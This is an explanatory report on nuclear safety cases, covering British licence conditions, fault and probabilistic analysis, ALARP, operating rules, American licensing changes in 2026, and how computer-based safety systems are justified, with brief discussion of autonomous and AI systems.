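# Nuclear safety cases and systems that make their own decisions

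## What a nuclear safety case contains

A nuclear safety case is a documented argument, with supporting evidence, that a nuclear plant or an activity at one is safe enough to go ahead. In Great Britain, anyone who wants to run a reactor, a fuel plant or a store for spent fuel needs a nuclear site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Condition 23 of the standard licence legally requires the holder to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. Regulators elsewhere ask for similar material under other names, and the closest American equivalent is the safety analysis report.

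Engineers developed the safety case for pumps, valves, relays and, later, computer programs, whose behaviour they could specify, analyse and test before the plant started up. A system that makes its own decisions is harder to cover, because nobody can list all of its choices beforehand. How serious that problem is depends on which parts of the case rely on listing possibilities in advance.

### Who owns it and who reads it

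ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, gives the current British definition in *Safety cases*, a guide for inspectors issued in June 2026. It defines a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by evidence, to justify nuclear safety" at each stage of an installation's life, from design to decommissioning. ONR uses the term both for all the documents that make up the argument and for any part of them that it receives. A case can cover an entire site, one building, a modification or a single operation.

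The case belongs to the dutyholder, the organisation legally responsible for safety, usually the company that holds the site licence. The dutyholder may hire contractors to write much of the case but cannot hand over the responsibility. ONR expects the dutyholder to keep enough expertise in-house to understand the case, its assumptions and the limits that follow from them.

The dutyholder is also the safety case's main reader. Operators and maintenance staff need to find the limits they work within, managers rely on it when they make decisions, and engineers have to keep it up to date. Outside reviewers, including ONR, should be able to follow it too, but ONR wants it written for the people who run the plant.

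In practice, many cases are no longer written for those people. The June guide replaced two older ones after a government-commissioned taskforce called for a reset. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) contrasts working documents that support safe operation with documents that companies produce mainly to satisfy a regulatory process. The standards did not change, except for some new, high-level guidance on using AI to produce the case. Under this guidance, a dutyholder should disclose where it has used AI to draft text, assemble arguments or carry out safety analysis, and should check the results.

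A typical safety case is a pyramid of documents. The overall safety report at the top contains the main claims, a description of the facility, its main hazards and a summary of the legal position. The next level contains reports on design, construction and operation, and the level below that contains the calculations, test results, training records and operating data. ONR does not require this layout or any particular notation.

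### Standards, plant description and safety functions

A nuclear safety case contains, in rough order, inputs, a demonstration of safety, and outputs. The inputs are the company's safety policy and safety philosophy, and the engineering standards and analysis methods it has adopted.

Inspectors judge safety cases against their own benchmarks, which ONR is revising. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) is the consultation draft of the new edition. The Nuclear Industry Association, a trade body, reported in *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new safety rules* (2026) that the final text was due in December 2026, so details may still change. The central idea in the draft's philosophy is defence in depth. The draft sets out five layers of protection, as independent of one another as the designers can make them, so that when one fails the next compensates.

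| Level | Aim | Typical means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, sound construction and maintenance |
| 2 | Detect abnormal operation and stop it escalating | Control systems, alarms, operating procedures |
| 3 | Control the faults the plant was designed for | Safety systems, multiple physical barriers |
| 4 | Control severe conditions beyond those faults | Accident management equipment and procedures |
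| 5 | Limit the harm from a release | Emergency response on and off the site |

ONR also ranks safety measures in order of preference. It prefers passive measures, such as a shielding wall, followed by systems that start automatically, systems that a person has to start, and finally administrative rules.

The safety case then describes the plant's processes, radioactive contents and modes of operation. This description is often wrong because builders depart from drawings, components age, and small modifications accumulate until the safety argument no longer matches the actual plant. ONR lists all of these among the symptoms of a poor case.

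The dutyholder then identifies the safety functions, which are what people or the plant must do to prevent or limit harm. The three fundamental functions for a power reactor are controlling the nuclear reaction, removing heat and confining radioactive material. Analysts break these down into more detailed functions and rank each by what would happen if it failed and how likely the plant is to need it. In ONR's illustrative scheme, Category A functions play a principal role in nuclear safety, Category B functions make a significant contribution, and Category C covers the rest.

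The ranking carries over to equipment. Equipment that is a principal means of delivering a Category A function is Class 1, so it has to meet the strictest standards and needs the strongest evidence. Where equipment of different classes connects, a failure in the lower-class equipment must not spread to the higher-class equipment. Any device that prevents this spread takes the higher class, which is important for proposals to put a simple guard between an AI component and the plant.

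### Fault analysis

In fault analysis, analysts first try to list every initiating fault, meaning any event that could begin a sequence ending in a significant radiation dose or an escape of radioactive material. The list includes equipment failures, human errors, fires and floods inside the site, and earthquakes outside it. ONR wants the search for these faults to be systematic, auditable and comprehensive, and to cover every operating state.

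Design basis analysis takes a bounded part of that list and shows that the plant can withstand each fault on it. Analysts may leave out internal faults that they expect less often than about once in 100,000 years, and faults whose consequences would be small even without protection. For everything that remains they make deliberately unfavourable assumptions:

- the worst single failure occurs somewhere in the safety measures that are meant to respond
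- the worst combination of equipment that the rules permit is out of service for maintenance
- the plant starts from the least favourable state that the operating rules allow
- ordinary equipment, which nobody has designated as a safety measure, does nothing to help.

Under these assumptions, the safety measures should still bring the plant to a stable, safe state, with at least one barrier around the radioactive material intact, no significant release and no significant dose to anyone. If the analysts cannot show this, they have to say so and justify it, and ONR has dose levels for judging the result. The upper level for a person off the site is 1 millisievert (the usual unit of radiation dose) for a fault more frequent than once in 1,000 years, and 100 millisieverts for one expected between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 years. A fault slightly worse than the one analysed should not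 lead to a far worse outcome, a jump that engineers call a cliff edge.

The results go into a table called the fault schedule. Each line lists an initiating fault, its frequency, its potential consequences, the safety measures that deal with it, and how often the whole sequence is expected to occur once those measures are taken into account.

Probabilistic safety analysis has a different job. Here analysts use their best estimates in place of pessimistic ones, follow each fault through the possible successes and failures of the equipment and people that respond to it, and add up the frequencies and consequences across the plant. The basic step is a multiplication. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reactor loses a coolant pump once in a hundred years, and that the automatic shutdown system fails on one demand in ten thousand. The second figure is its probability of failure on demand.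 Then the pump fails and the shutdown system fails with it at a frequency of

10⁻² per year × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶ per year,

or once in a million years. If that sequence could give somebody off the site more than 1,000 millisieverts, it would reach, on its own, the level at which ONR stops pressing for improvement. That level applies to the total for all such accidents at a facility. The level above which ONR calls the risk unacceptable is a hundred times higher, at 10⁻⁴ per year.

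Adding a second shutdown system that failed once in a hundred demands, independently of the first, would reduce the figure to 10⁻⁸. But a design error, a software error or a fire can disable both systems together. If that happened on only one demand in 100,000, the figure would be about 10⁻⁷, about ten times worse than if the failures were independent. ONR therefore regards common cause failure, rather than the number of backups, as what limits the reliability a dutyholder can claim. It looks for diversity, meaning systems that differ in design and in how they detect trouble.

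Besides estimating the total risk, the analysis shows designers where the risk is concentrated. ONR expects an explanation of any class of accident or feature of the plant that accounts for a disproportionate share, of the order of a tenth of the risk or more. The results are only as reliable as the input data. Analysts can draw failure rates for pumps from long experience, but for software and human error they often have to use models, which they must justify separately.

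### Equipment, people and the ALARP test

After stating what must work, the dutyholder has to show that it will, which ONR calls substantiation. For equipment, this means calculations, modelling and independent review, followed by a qualification programme. Where practical, the programme should include a physical demonstration that the item does its job in the conditions and within the time that the safety case assumes. For example, a valve that must close during a steam leak would be tested in a chamber full of steam.

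Human actions also need substantiation. The dutyholder can rely on an operator only if the operator has enough time, adequate information to diagnose the fault, and suitable procedures and training. For power reactors, ONR follows the international practice that no critical safety function should need human intervention for roughly the first 30 minutes after a fault, unless the dutyholder justifies something else. Operators should be able to start a safety system but not cancel one that is acting correctly. The safety case therefore already includes a component, the human operator, whose possible choices nobody can list in full, and the dutyholder handles this by keeping the claims about that component narrow.

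Even a plant that meets all the numerical benchmarks may not satisfy the law. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, which the industry calls ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". ONR's *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* explains the test, which goes back to a 1949 court case about a coal mine, Edwards v National Coal Board. The dutyholder weighs the money, time and trouble a further safety measure would take against the risk it would remove. It may decline the measure only if the burden is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so a measure whose burden is only somewhat greater than its benefit is still compulsory. The dutyholder cannot take its own ability to pay into account.

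The argument is mainly qualitative, although a cost-benefit analysis can support it. In it, the dutyholder explains what more it could do to reduce the risk and why it should not do so. For familiar hazards, the dutyholder can shorten the argument by using relevant good practice, the established controls that normally bring a given risk down to ALARP. "Good" here means good enough, and the law does not require the best practice found anywhere. For novel technology, the dutyholder can use existing practice only as a starting point and has to give a more detailed justification. This would apply to an autonomous system in most nuclear uses.

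### Operating rules and the other outputs

A safety argument holds only under the conditions it assumes. The safety case must therefore tell the plant's operators what those conditions are, and its most important outputs for this purpose are the operating rules. ONR's *Limits and conditions for nuclear safety (Operating Rules)* covers limits on temperature, pressure and power, the settings at which safety systems start, the minimum equipment and staff that must be available, and how long a safety measure may be out of service. Operators must be able to measure or check whatever a rule refers to. For example, the analysis may limit how fast heat passes through the surface of the fuel, but operators cannot read that rate from a control room instrument, so the rule should where possible give limiting pressures and temperatures.

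ONR illustrates the method with a glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle plutonium through built-in gloves. Too much plutonium in one place can start a chain reaction. Suppose analysis shows that four canisters of plutonium are safe together but cannot show that five are. If the work needs only one canister at a time, the rule for normal operation permits one. Safety measures prevent more than two from being present, which allows for a foreseeable mistake. The absolute safety limit is four. Each figure belongs to a different level of defence in depth, and the differences between them are the safety margin.

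Rules can also allow temporary departures. A reactor that normally needs all four of its emergency feed pumps might be permitted to run on three for 24 hours during planned maintenance, with a limit on power or extra checks elsewhere.

The other outputs work the same way. If the analysts assumed that a pump is tested every month, that test goes into the maintenance schedule. Operating instructions set out what staff should do, whereas an operating rule states only the limit. Training prepares staff for the actions that the case relies on, and emergency plans cover what to do if all other measures fail. ONR looks for what it calls a golden thread from each rule back to the part of the case that produced it. Following the rules does not by itself mean that risk is ALARP, so the dutyholder must keep looking for reasonable improvements.

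### One claim followed down to its evidence

The reasoning in a safety case has three parts. A claim asserts something about safety, an argument explains why the claim follows, and the evidence is the body of facts that supports the reasoning. ONR gives as an example the claim that fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products, in normal operation and in anticipated faults. Fission products are the intensely radioactive remains of split uranium atoms. In most power reactors the fuel is a stack of pellets inside a sealed metal tube, the cladding, so the claim amounts to saying that the tubes will not leak. An engineer might divide it up like this:

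| Supporting claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The tubes are sound at the start and stay sound in service | Controlled manufacture, and a metal that tolerates heat, water and radiation for the planned life of the fuel | Manufacturing records, laboratory tests, examination of used fuel |
| The tubes do not overheat in normal operation | Limits on power, pressure and coolant temperature keep heat flow below the damaging level | Heat calculations, validation reports for the computer code, plant measurements |
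| The tubes do not overheat in an anticipated fault | The reactor shuts down before heat flow reaches the damaging level | Calculations for each fault, shutdown tests, reliability data |

The loss of a coolant pump illustrates the last row. Less water flows past the fuel, and the tubes get hotter. Beyond a certain rate of heat flow, a layer of steam covers them and their temperature climbs steeply. The argument is that instruments detect the falling flow, the protection system trips the reactor (shuts it down automatically), control rods drop into the core, and power falls before the steam layer can form. The evidence would include a second-by-second calculation of the whole event, a report comparing the computer code with experiments on electrically heated rods, timed drops of the real control rods, and calibration records for the flow instruments.

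Each piece of evidence holds only under certain conditions. The calculation started from a maximum power, which becomes an operating rule. It also assumed that the rods fall within a certain time, so the maintenance schedule needs to include a test of the rods. The experiments covered a certain range of pressures, and ONR expects analysts to justify going beyond the range of their data. A reviewer who doubts the top-level claim can trace it to a particular test report and dispute that report.

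### Where the case depends on lists

The fuel claim covers anticipated faults, so it depends on someone having identified them, as does the rest of the case. Analysts derive the safety functions from normal operation and the fault sequences they have identified. Each line of the fault schedule pairs a known fault with a known response. A probability of failure on demand is meaningful only if engineers can define the demand and the correct response to it. Qualification tests reproduce the conditions that the analysis predicted. ONR expects any safety case to be complete, meaning that it considers all activities, modes of operation, faults and hazards.

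To keep the list of possible events manageable, analysts group similar faults, add their frequencies together and analyse one case severe enough to cover the whole group. A single calculation of pump failure, at the highest permitted power and the lowest permitted flow, can stand for thousands of milder ones. This works only if the engineers know which member of the group is the worst. For the temperature of a metal tube they usually do, because they know from physics which direction of change is dangerous.

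ONR does not assume that the list of faults is perfect. For the most hazardous facilities it also wants severe accident analysis, because the other analyses "may be incorrect or incomplete" and a safety measure could fail in a way nobody predicted. ONR notes that a wide range of faults tends to lead to a limited set of severe accident states, such as hydrogen building up inside the containment building, and designers can provide for those states whatever caused them. This protects against gaps in the list of faults, but only late in the sequence, at level 4, and only if there is a manageable set of states to design for.

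### Automation and autonomy

Plenty of equipment in a nuclear plant already acts without waiting for a person, and a safety case can cover it without difficulty. *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, a September 2024 joint paper by the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), ONR and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), explains how this equipment differs from an autonomous system. The paper is neither a requirement nor formal guidance in any of the three countries, and the regulators acknowledge that other definitions exist.

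They use "automation" to mean acting on a specific task according to rules fixed in advance. Their example is the reactor protection system, which operates when measurements of the process pass defined limits. A reactor trip is still automation even though it can be very fast and need no human approval. An engineer can write down the limit and the action, test one against the other, and enter both on the fault schedule.

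Autonomy is a set of capabilities that lets a system respond to situations its designers did not program or anticipate before deployment. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC add that an autonomous system that uses AI directs its own behaviour to some degree and can compensate for failures without outside help. They distinguish AI from autonomy. Engineers may be able to build an autonomous system without AI, and many uses of AI only advise a person who then decides.

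## How a safety case is used to permit operation and change

Even with a nuclear site licence, a British company may not build, start up, alter or dismantle a plant until it has justified the safety of that particular step. Several of the licence's 36 standard conditions require this. The company writes the safety case, has people outside the project check it, and approves it. For the steps that matter most for safety, ONR then decides whether the work may go ahead.

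### The licence conditions

Four of the conditions matter most for the safety case:

- Condition 14 (safety documentation) requires a sound process for writing and assessing safety cases in every phase from design to decommissioning.
- Condition 15 (periodic review) requires the company to go back over its safety cases systematically and reassess them.
- Condition 22 (modifications) requires it to control changes to an existing plant, and experiments on it, and to justify the safety of each one in writing. Changes to software count as well as changes to steel.
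- Condition 23 (operating rules), which contains the basic duty to produce a safety case, also requires the company to draw its operating limits from that case and keep the plant within them.

According to ONR's *LC 14*, a January 2026 guide for inspectors, ONR can insist on approving any part of the condition 14 process, and the company then cannot change that part without ONR's approval. Other conditions require the same kind of written justification for construction, design changes during construction, commissioning and decommissioning.

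### From first design to cleared site

ONR does not prescribe the stages of a plant's life, and companies may merge or split them. The first safety case is usually written while the plant is still being designed, and it consists mostly of intentions. The designer identifies the main hazards over the plant's whole life, sets the safety criteria and shows in outline how the plant is likely to meet them. At this stage, ONR will assess a reactor design through Generic Design Assessment even if nobody holds a licence to build it. If satisfied, ONR confirms that the design is acceptable in principle for Great Britain. A company that wants to build the reactor still needs a site licence and a safety case for that site.

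Before construction, the company must show that the detailed design meets the safety objectives, with evidence on how the systems fit together, how reliable they are and which engineering codes they follow. Because concrete is hard to correct later, ONR wants confidence at this stage that the structure will deliver its safety functions and that the layout does not rule out safe operation. ONR then decides whether construction may start.

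Commissioning often has two parts, inactive (without radioactive material) and active (with it). By this stage the case has to describe the plant as built. The company shows that every system important to safety works, confirms the operating limits and checks that earlier assumptions still hold. It cannot demonstrate some things yet, such as how a reactor core behaves at power, which nobody can measure before the core contains fuel. It has to list these and justify going ahead before they are demonstrated. ONR can set hold points, for example before the first fuel goes into the core, and the company waits at each one until ONR lets it continue.

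For full operation, the company settles the remaining questions from commissioning and produces a case with fully developed arguments and evidence. It then has to update the case when it modifies the plant, equipment fails or inspections find something unexpected. The hazards change after the plant closes. A reactor that has shut down permanently no longer needs its control rods to drop quickly, but its spent fuel still needs cooling, so a new case sets out which safety functions are still needed. The decommissioning case covers dismantling, sometimes one task at a time. The final case has to show that the cleared site meets the criteria for ending the licence.

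A company may carry an unresolved problem from one stage into the next only if it can justify doing so and has a plan to fix it. This allowance is easy to abuse. ONR's list of symptoms of a poor safety case includes shortfalls that the company could easily have fixed but has put off to an action plan with uncertain dates.

Inside the company, the reviewers are much the same at every stage. Peer reviewers check that the authors have identified the hazards properly and used accepted criteria and methods. Documents of higher safety significance may also need an independent nuclear safety assessment by people outside both the group that produced the case and the group that will run the plant. These documents then go to the company's Nuclear Safety Committee, an advisory panel that includes independent members. Suitably senior managers must approve the documents before the activity starts.

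### One modification, from proposal to permission

This invented example follows the steps in ONR's guidance. A company has a store full of drums of radioactive waste, and the overhead crane that moves them is wearing out. An engineer proposes a new, remotely operated handling machine. The company first compares the options, including repairing the old crane, because ONR looks for that comparison as a formal step. The people who will drive and maintain the machine also take part.

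Next, the company classifies the modification by its safety significance, which determines how much review it will get. The classification depends on the potential hazard, including the harm that could follow if somebody conceived or carried out the change badly, and not on the estimated risk. The engineer therefore cannot justify a low category by citing the machine's reliable brakes, because the mistake may be in the brakes themselves. A dropped drum could split and spread radioactive dust through the building, so this modification goes into a high category.

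The people writing the justification then look for new faults, such as the machine dropping a drum, driving it into a wall, losing power with a drum in the air or toppling in an earthquake. They also have to cover the installation, when contractors may be moving several tonnes of steel above drums already in the store. And they have to check the effect on other safety cases, because the earthquake analysis for the building may have assumed the weight of the old crane.

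A peer reviewer might notice that the authors have assumed that the drums are sound, although some are forty years old and rusting. The independent assessor might ask why the machine has to lift drums so high. After those reviews, the Nuclear Safety Committee considers the case and gives its advice, and a senior manager decides whether to approve it.

ONR's involvement depends on how much harm a change could cause. Under condition 22, ONR can require the company to get its consent before beginning a modification or moving from one stage of it to the next. For a change like this one, ONR might permit installation first, and the handling of real drums only after trials with dummy ones. If the company wanted to fit a different lamp to the machine, it would approve the work itself, and ONR might see the papers only if an inspector happened to sample them.

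### From the case to the shift

Suppose tests show a drum survives a fall of three metres. An operating rule might cap the lifting height at two and a half metres. The operating instruction sets out the driver's route and the checks to make before each lift. A switch cuts off the hoist at the permitted height, and the maintenance schedule includes a regular test of the switch because the safety case relies on it. Drivers practise recovering a drum that has stuck in mid-air. If the switch fails its test, the shift manager should be able to look up what to do, which is probably to stop lifting until someone repairs it.

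This connection can fail completely. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan with 14 service personnel on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, whose criticisms ONR reprints for its inspectors, found that operators at the aircraft's base did not know the original safety case existed. The case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a site of the manufacturer, BAE Systems.

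### The ten-yearly review

Equipment ages and standards rise, so a plant can fall below current standards even if it always complies with its safety case. Condition 15 therefore requires periodic safety reviews. It sets no interval, but ONR expects a review at least every ten years unless there is a robust justification for a longer gap. A civil reactor normally has its first review within ten years of fuel loading.

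The reviewers compare the plant with current standards and with those of the year it was built. They inspect the condition of the equipment, ask whether the company still has the people and knowledge it needs, and look at least ten years ahead. At a high-hazard site, the company typically has a plan ready two years before it submits the review. About a year after submission, ONR confirms its view and says what it intends to do. The company has until about three years after submission to finish the remaining improvements. It can also review a few topics at a time, but it must still combine the results into an overall assessment every ten years.

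If the reviewers find a major shortfall, ONR expects the company to act at once and not wait for the review to finish. A company that cannot make an adequate case for the whole of the next period needs an interim case, a planned shutdown date and a way of managing whatever hazards remain after shutdown. Managing the remaining hazards is the difficult part for a waste store, because the drums are still there after work stops.

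### The safety analysis report and 10 CFR 50.59

In the United States, a company that wants to build a reactor files a safety analysis report with the NRC. Under Part 50 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR), the older route, it submits a preliminary report to get a construction permit and a final one to get an operating licence. Under Part 52, it can apply for a single combined licence, and can refer to a design or site that the NRC has already reviewed.

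The report has much in common with a British safety case, but the NRC judges it against far more detailed requirements. Many of these are numerical limits on temperature, pressure or dose. For example, the calculated temperature of the fuel cladding must not exceed 2,200 °F (about 1,200 °C) after a loss of coolant. NRC staff also work from a Standard Review Plan, which sets out, chapter by chapter, what to check and what they can accept. The plan is guidance, so applicants can satisfy a regulation in another way if they explain the difference.

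After licensing, the final report becomes the baseline for judging changes. A section of the regulations known as 10 CFR 50.59 allows the plant's owner to make some of them without asking the NRC first. The change must not require an amendment to the technical specifications, which are the American counterpart of operating rules and form part of the licence. It must also pass a set of tests, which come down to these. The change must not:

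- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or the consequences of an accident or equipment malfunction that the report has analysed
- create the possibility of an accident of a different type, or a malfunction with a different result, from any in the report
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier against the release of radioactive material, such as the cladding
- depart from a method of analysis that the report describes.

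If the handling machine moved spent fuel at an American reactor, the owner would work through each of these tests, which always compare the change with the existing report. A machine that could drop fuel from a greater height than the report had analysed might well fail the test on consequences, and the owner would then have to apply for a licence amendment. A British company instead starts by assessing how much harm a badly conceived change could do, and ends by showing that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

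### The American changes of 2026

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed on 23 May 2025, directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives the deadline for the final rules as 18 months from that date, or 23 November 2026. Many of the rules were running late, and Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), last updated on 1 September, put several of the largest in early 2027.

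The NRC issued the biggest proposal on 1 July 2026, a 553-page package of 17 measures that NRC (2026) described as the agency's most comprehensive update to nuclear plant licensing in decades. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* explains that applicants could propose alternatives to fixed numerical criteria without applying for an exemption. New definitions would focus the safety analysis on "credible, realistic risks", with data-based thresholds for deciding which events a plant's design must withstand. For changes under 10 CFR 50.59, owners could use probabilistic safety analysis to show that an increase in risk is minimal. They could also adopt some new methods of analysis without prior approval if the NRC had approved their programme for validating such methods, so the NRC would review the programme rather than each model. The agency argues that the proposal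 keeps its existing safety standard, "reasonable assurance" of adequate protection, while removing unnecessary conservatism.

A narrower rule concerns demonstration reactors, which the Departments of Energy and War can authorise outside the NRC's licensing system. The final text of October 2026 allows a commercial applicant to cite such an authorisation, and the information behind it, to show that the design can perform its safety functions. The applicant must explain how the earlier work satisfies NRC requirements and address any differences in design, site, hazards or assumptions. The executive order had called for the NRC to look only at new risks. But Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026) reports that, after 136 comment submissions, the agency clarified that applicants remain responsible for meeting every applicable requirement.

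Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors* describes Part 53, an optional licensing route for many kinds of reactor that relies more on risk analysis and performance. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that in September the NRC proposed a second broad package of regulatory changes, for existing plants and new applicants. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent expert panel that advises the NRC, will concentrate on novel designs and safety-significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The projected dates in the table come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance.

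| Change | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| Part 53 | In force since 29 April 2026 |
| Demonstration data | Final on 22 October 2026. Takes effect 30 days after publication, which the NRC expected within a week |
| July licensing overhaul | Comments closed on 31 August 2026. Final rule projected for 26 February 2027 |
| September package | Proposed. Final rule projected for 31 March 2027 |
| Advisory committee's role | Final rule announced on 12 November 2026, with publication to follow |

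### Goals and rules

British regulation is mainly goal-setting. The law sets an outcome, and the company works out how to achieve it and persuades ONR that it has. In a rule-based regime, the regulator specifies much of the engineering solution in advance, and the applicant shows that it complies. An American applicant whose calculated cladding temperature is slightly below 2,200 °F has met that limit, whereas a British company with the same result still has to pass the ALARP test.

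Under prescriptive rules, an applicant knows in advance what will pass, and outsiders can check the result. But the rules reflect only what their writers knew at the time. Much of the American rulebook is based on large water-cooled reactors, so the developer of another kind of reactor may have to seek exemptions from requirements that make little sense for its design. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, has called exemptions "inefficient" and "not predictable". Under a goal-setting regime, the same developer needs no exemption, but it has to build the safety argument itself without a checklist, and ONR needs inspectors expert enough to judge that argument.

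In practice, each country uses some of both. ONR publishes dose levels and accepts established good practice, which work much like rules for familiar hazards. The NRC's "reasonable assurance" is a goal, and both Part 53 and the July proposal give applicants more room to argue for their own solutions. But on the same day in July, the NRC also proposed to delete ALARA ("as low as is reasonably achievable"), the closest American equivalent of ALARP, from its regulations and to rely more on explicit numerical limits for radiation doses.

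## How nuclear safety cases justify conventional software

Computer programs were hard to fit into a safety case long before anyone proposed putting AI in a nuclear plant. A conventional program follows fixed rules, but engineers cannot establish its reliability in the way they do for a pump. In Britain, the justification for software has two parts, one about how the developers made the program and one about what outsiders find when they examine it. An early form dates from 1991, when regulators were deciding whether to accept the computers that would shut down a new reactor at Sizewell in Suffolk.

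### Why software was already a hard case

Pumps fail mostly through wear, corrosion or a random defect in a part. A program does not wear out, but it can fail because somebody made a mistake in the specification, design or code, either at the start or during a later change. The mistake has no effect until a particular combination of inputs makes the program run the faulty part.

A successful software test supports only limited conclusions. *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (1997), a British expert study group's report for the Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations, attributes this to the discontinuous nature of software. If a steel beam carries ten tonnes, an engineer can be confident that it carries nine. But a program that stores readings as 16-bit numbers may handle 32,767 correctly and turn 32,768 into a negative number. The study group concluded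 that engineers must assume design faults even in programs of "surprisingly modest size and complexity". The most serious errors generally arise at the start, when people decide what the system should do.

Backups also help less with software than with pumps. A second computer running the same program protects the plant against a broken circuit board but hardly at all against a mistake in the program. Both computers tend to receive the same inputs, so a fault that shows up once in 100 demands disables both at once (a common cause failure), and the pair still fails once in 100 demands.

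A second program written by another team improves reliability, but by less than multiplying the two programs' failure rates suggests. Both teams are likely to find the same situations difficult, and they may work from the same mistaken specification. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one demand in 100 is difficult, and that each program fails on a tenth of the difficult demands and never on the others. Each program then fails once in 1,000 demands, and multiplying the two rates gives one joint failure in a million. But even if the programs fail independently on the difficult demands, the true rate is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times higher. The study group concluded that claims of extremely high reliability that assume complete independence between programs "are not believable".

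### Production excellence

The British procedure is in ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors also known as technical assessment guide 46. It applies whenever a dutyholder claims that a computer-based safety system fails on fewer than about three demands in ten, which includes almost every useful claim. The dutyholder first has to justify using a computer at all, because its complexity makes safety harder to demonstrate.

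The first part of the justification is production excellence, a demonstration that the development was sound from the initial specification to the commissioned system. In outline, it goes like this:

1. The developers write an unambiguous and comprehensive specification of what the system must do, and check it. Everything later depends on this document, which AI components generally lack, according to Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a consultancy report for ONR.
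2. They design and write the program to recognised nuclear standards, under a quality management system, and keep it as simple as they can.
3. At the end of each phase they verify the work, which means checking that it meets the requirements passed down from the phase before.
4. People who took no part in the specification or design validate the complete system by testing it against the specification. The tests should run every line of code at least once. For a Class 1 system they should also cover the branches and paths that the program can take through the code.
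5. After installation, the dutyholder shows that the system works with the real plant, using a demonstration devised by people outside the specification, design and manufacture. For a Class 1 reactor safety system, ONR suggests something like 12 months of testing on site before active commissioning.

Few projects do all of this perfectly. Where the dutyholder finds a weakness, it has to add a compensating activity aimed at it. For example, if the developers kept poor records of their code reviews, somebody might review the code again.

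Good development makes mistakes less likely, but a careful team can still produce a faulty program, and the team's records cannot be converted into a failure probability. Testing the finished product is not enough on its own either. ONR and other nuclear regulators state in their common position on safety-critical software that assessment cannot be limited to the end product, because the quality of specification, design and coding has an important effect on it.

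### Independent confidence-building measures

In the second part, people independent of the supplier check the final delivered program after the manufacturer has completed its own tests and repairs. Where they reasonably can, they use different methods and tools from the manufacturer's. If both sides used the same analysis tool, both could miss a fault that the tool cannot detect.

In static analysis, assessors examine the code without running it, looking for faults such as values that the program uses before setting them. In dynamic testing, they run the program and compare what it does with what it should do. They also review the design process and audit the manufacturer's test programme. The list of checks is more flexible for less critical systems. EDF Energy (2024), which runs Britain's operating nuclear power stations, describes options including commissioning and proof-test records,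 certification, reviews of the software tools, and experience from prior use.

If the assessors find only a few isolated errors, these can simply be corrected. If they find many, ONR regards the production process itself as suspect, because it probably let other errors through too. The dutyholder must then re-examine the whole process for similar errors, correct them, and repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence. Extra strength in one of the two parts of the justification can reduce what ONR expects from the other, but both must be sound.

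Independent static analysis can be difficult in practice because it needs the source code (the version of the program that people write and read), which manufacturers of off-the-shelf devices may not want to hand over. ONR expects dutyholders to make reasonable efforts to get the source code for systems of every class, and to explain why if they fail.

### The best claim a computer can support

With current techniques, the lowest probability of failure on demand that ONR accepts for any single computer-based safety system is 10⁻⁴, or one failure in 10,000 demands. For less important systems, the limits are looser and ONR expects less analysis.

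| Safety class | Normal claim | Best claim, with stronger evidence | Typical static analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ | All of the below, plus boundary values, formal inspections and run-time errors |
| Class 2 | 10⁻² | 10⁻³ | Design review, control flow and data flow |
| Class 3 | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻² | Design review |

The 10⁻⁴ limit is a judgement about what anyone can demonstrate. A particular program may well be better than the limit, or even perfect, but the dutyholder could not show it. ONR could accept a lower figure if software engineering improves, and it scheduled the guide's next major review for December 2026. It already allows dutyholders to use a best estimate below 10⁻⁴ in probabilistic safety analysis in particular circumstances, but they cannot use that estimate as the claim that the software's own justification has to support.

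ONR also limits the credit dutyholders can claim for several minor control systems together. If each were credited with preventing a few faults, the combined credit could make a dangerous fault look rare enough to need little protection. Because the systems' software might fail together, ONR's inspectors should normally accept no more than a tenfold reduction from all of them combined in one fault sequence. Inspectors should also reject any claim that a computer's self-checks detect 100% of its hardware faults.

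### How many failure-free tests support a claim

Most of the evidence for a program is qualitative, but one method, statistical testing, is quantitative. Engineers present the system with simulated demands, chosen at random from those it could face in service, and count the failures. This works only for systems that act on demand, such as a shutdown system, not for those that control something continuously.

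Suppose the true probability of failure on demand is p. The system survives one test with probability 1 − p and survives n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers want to be able to say that a system as bad as p would probably have failed at least once. If they want confidence C in that statement, a system as bad as p must have no more than a 1 − C chance of passing every test:

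(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C

Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative, gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

| Claimed probability of failure on demand | Confidence | Tests needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 95% | 2,995 |
| 0.0001 | 95% | 29,956 |
| 0.0001 | 99% | 46,050 |

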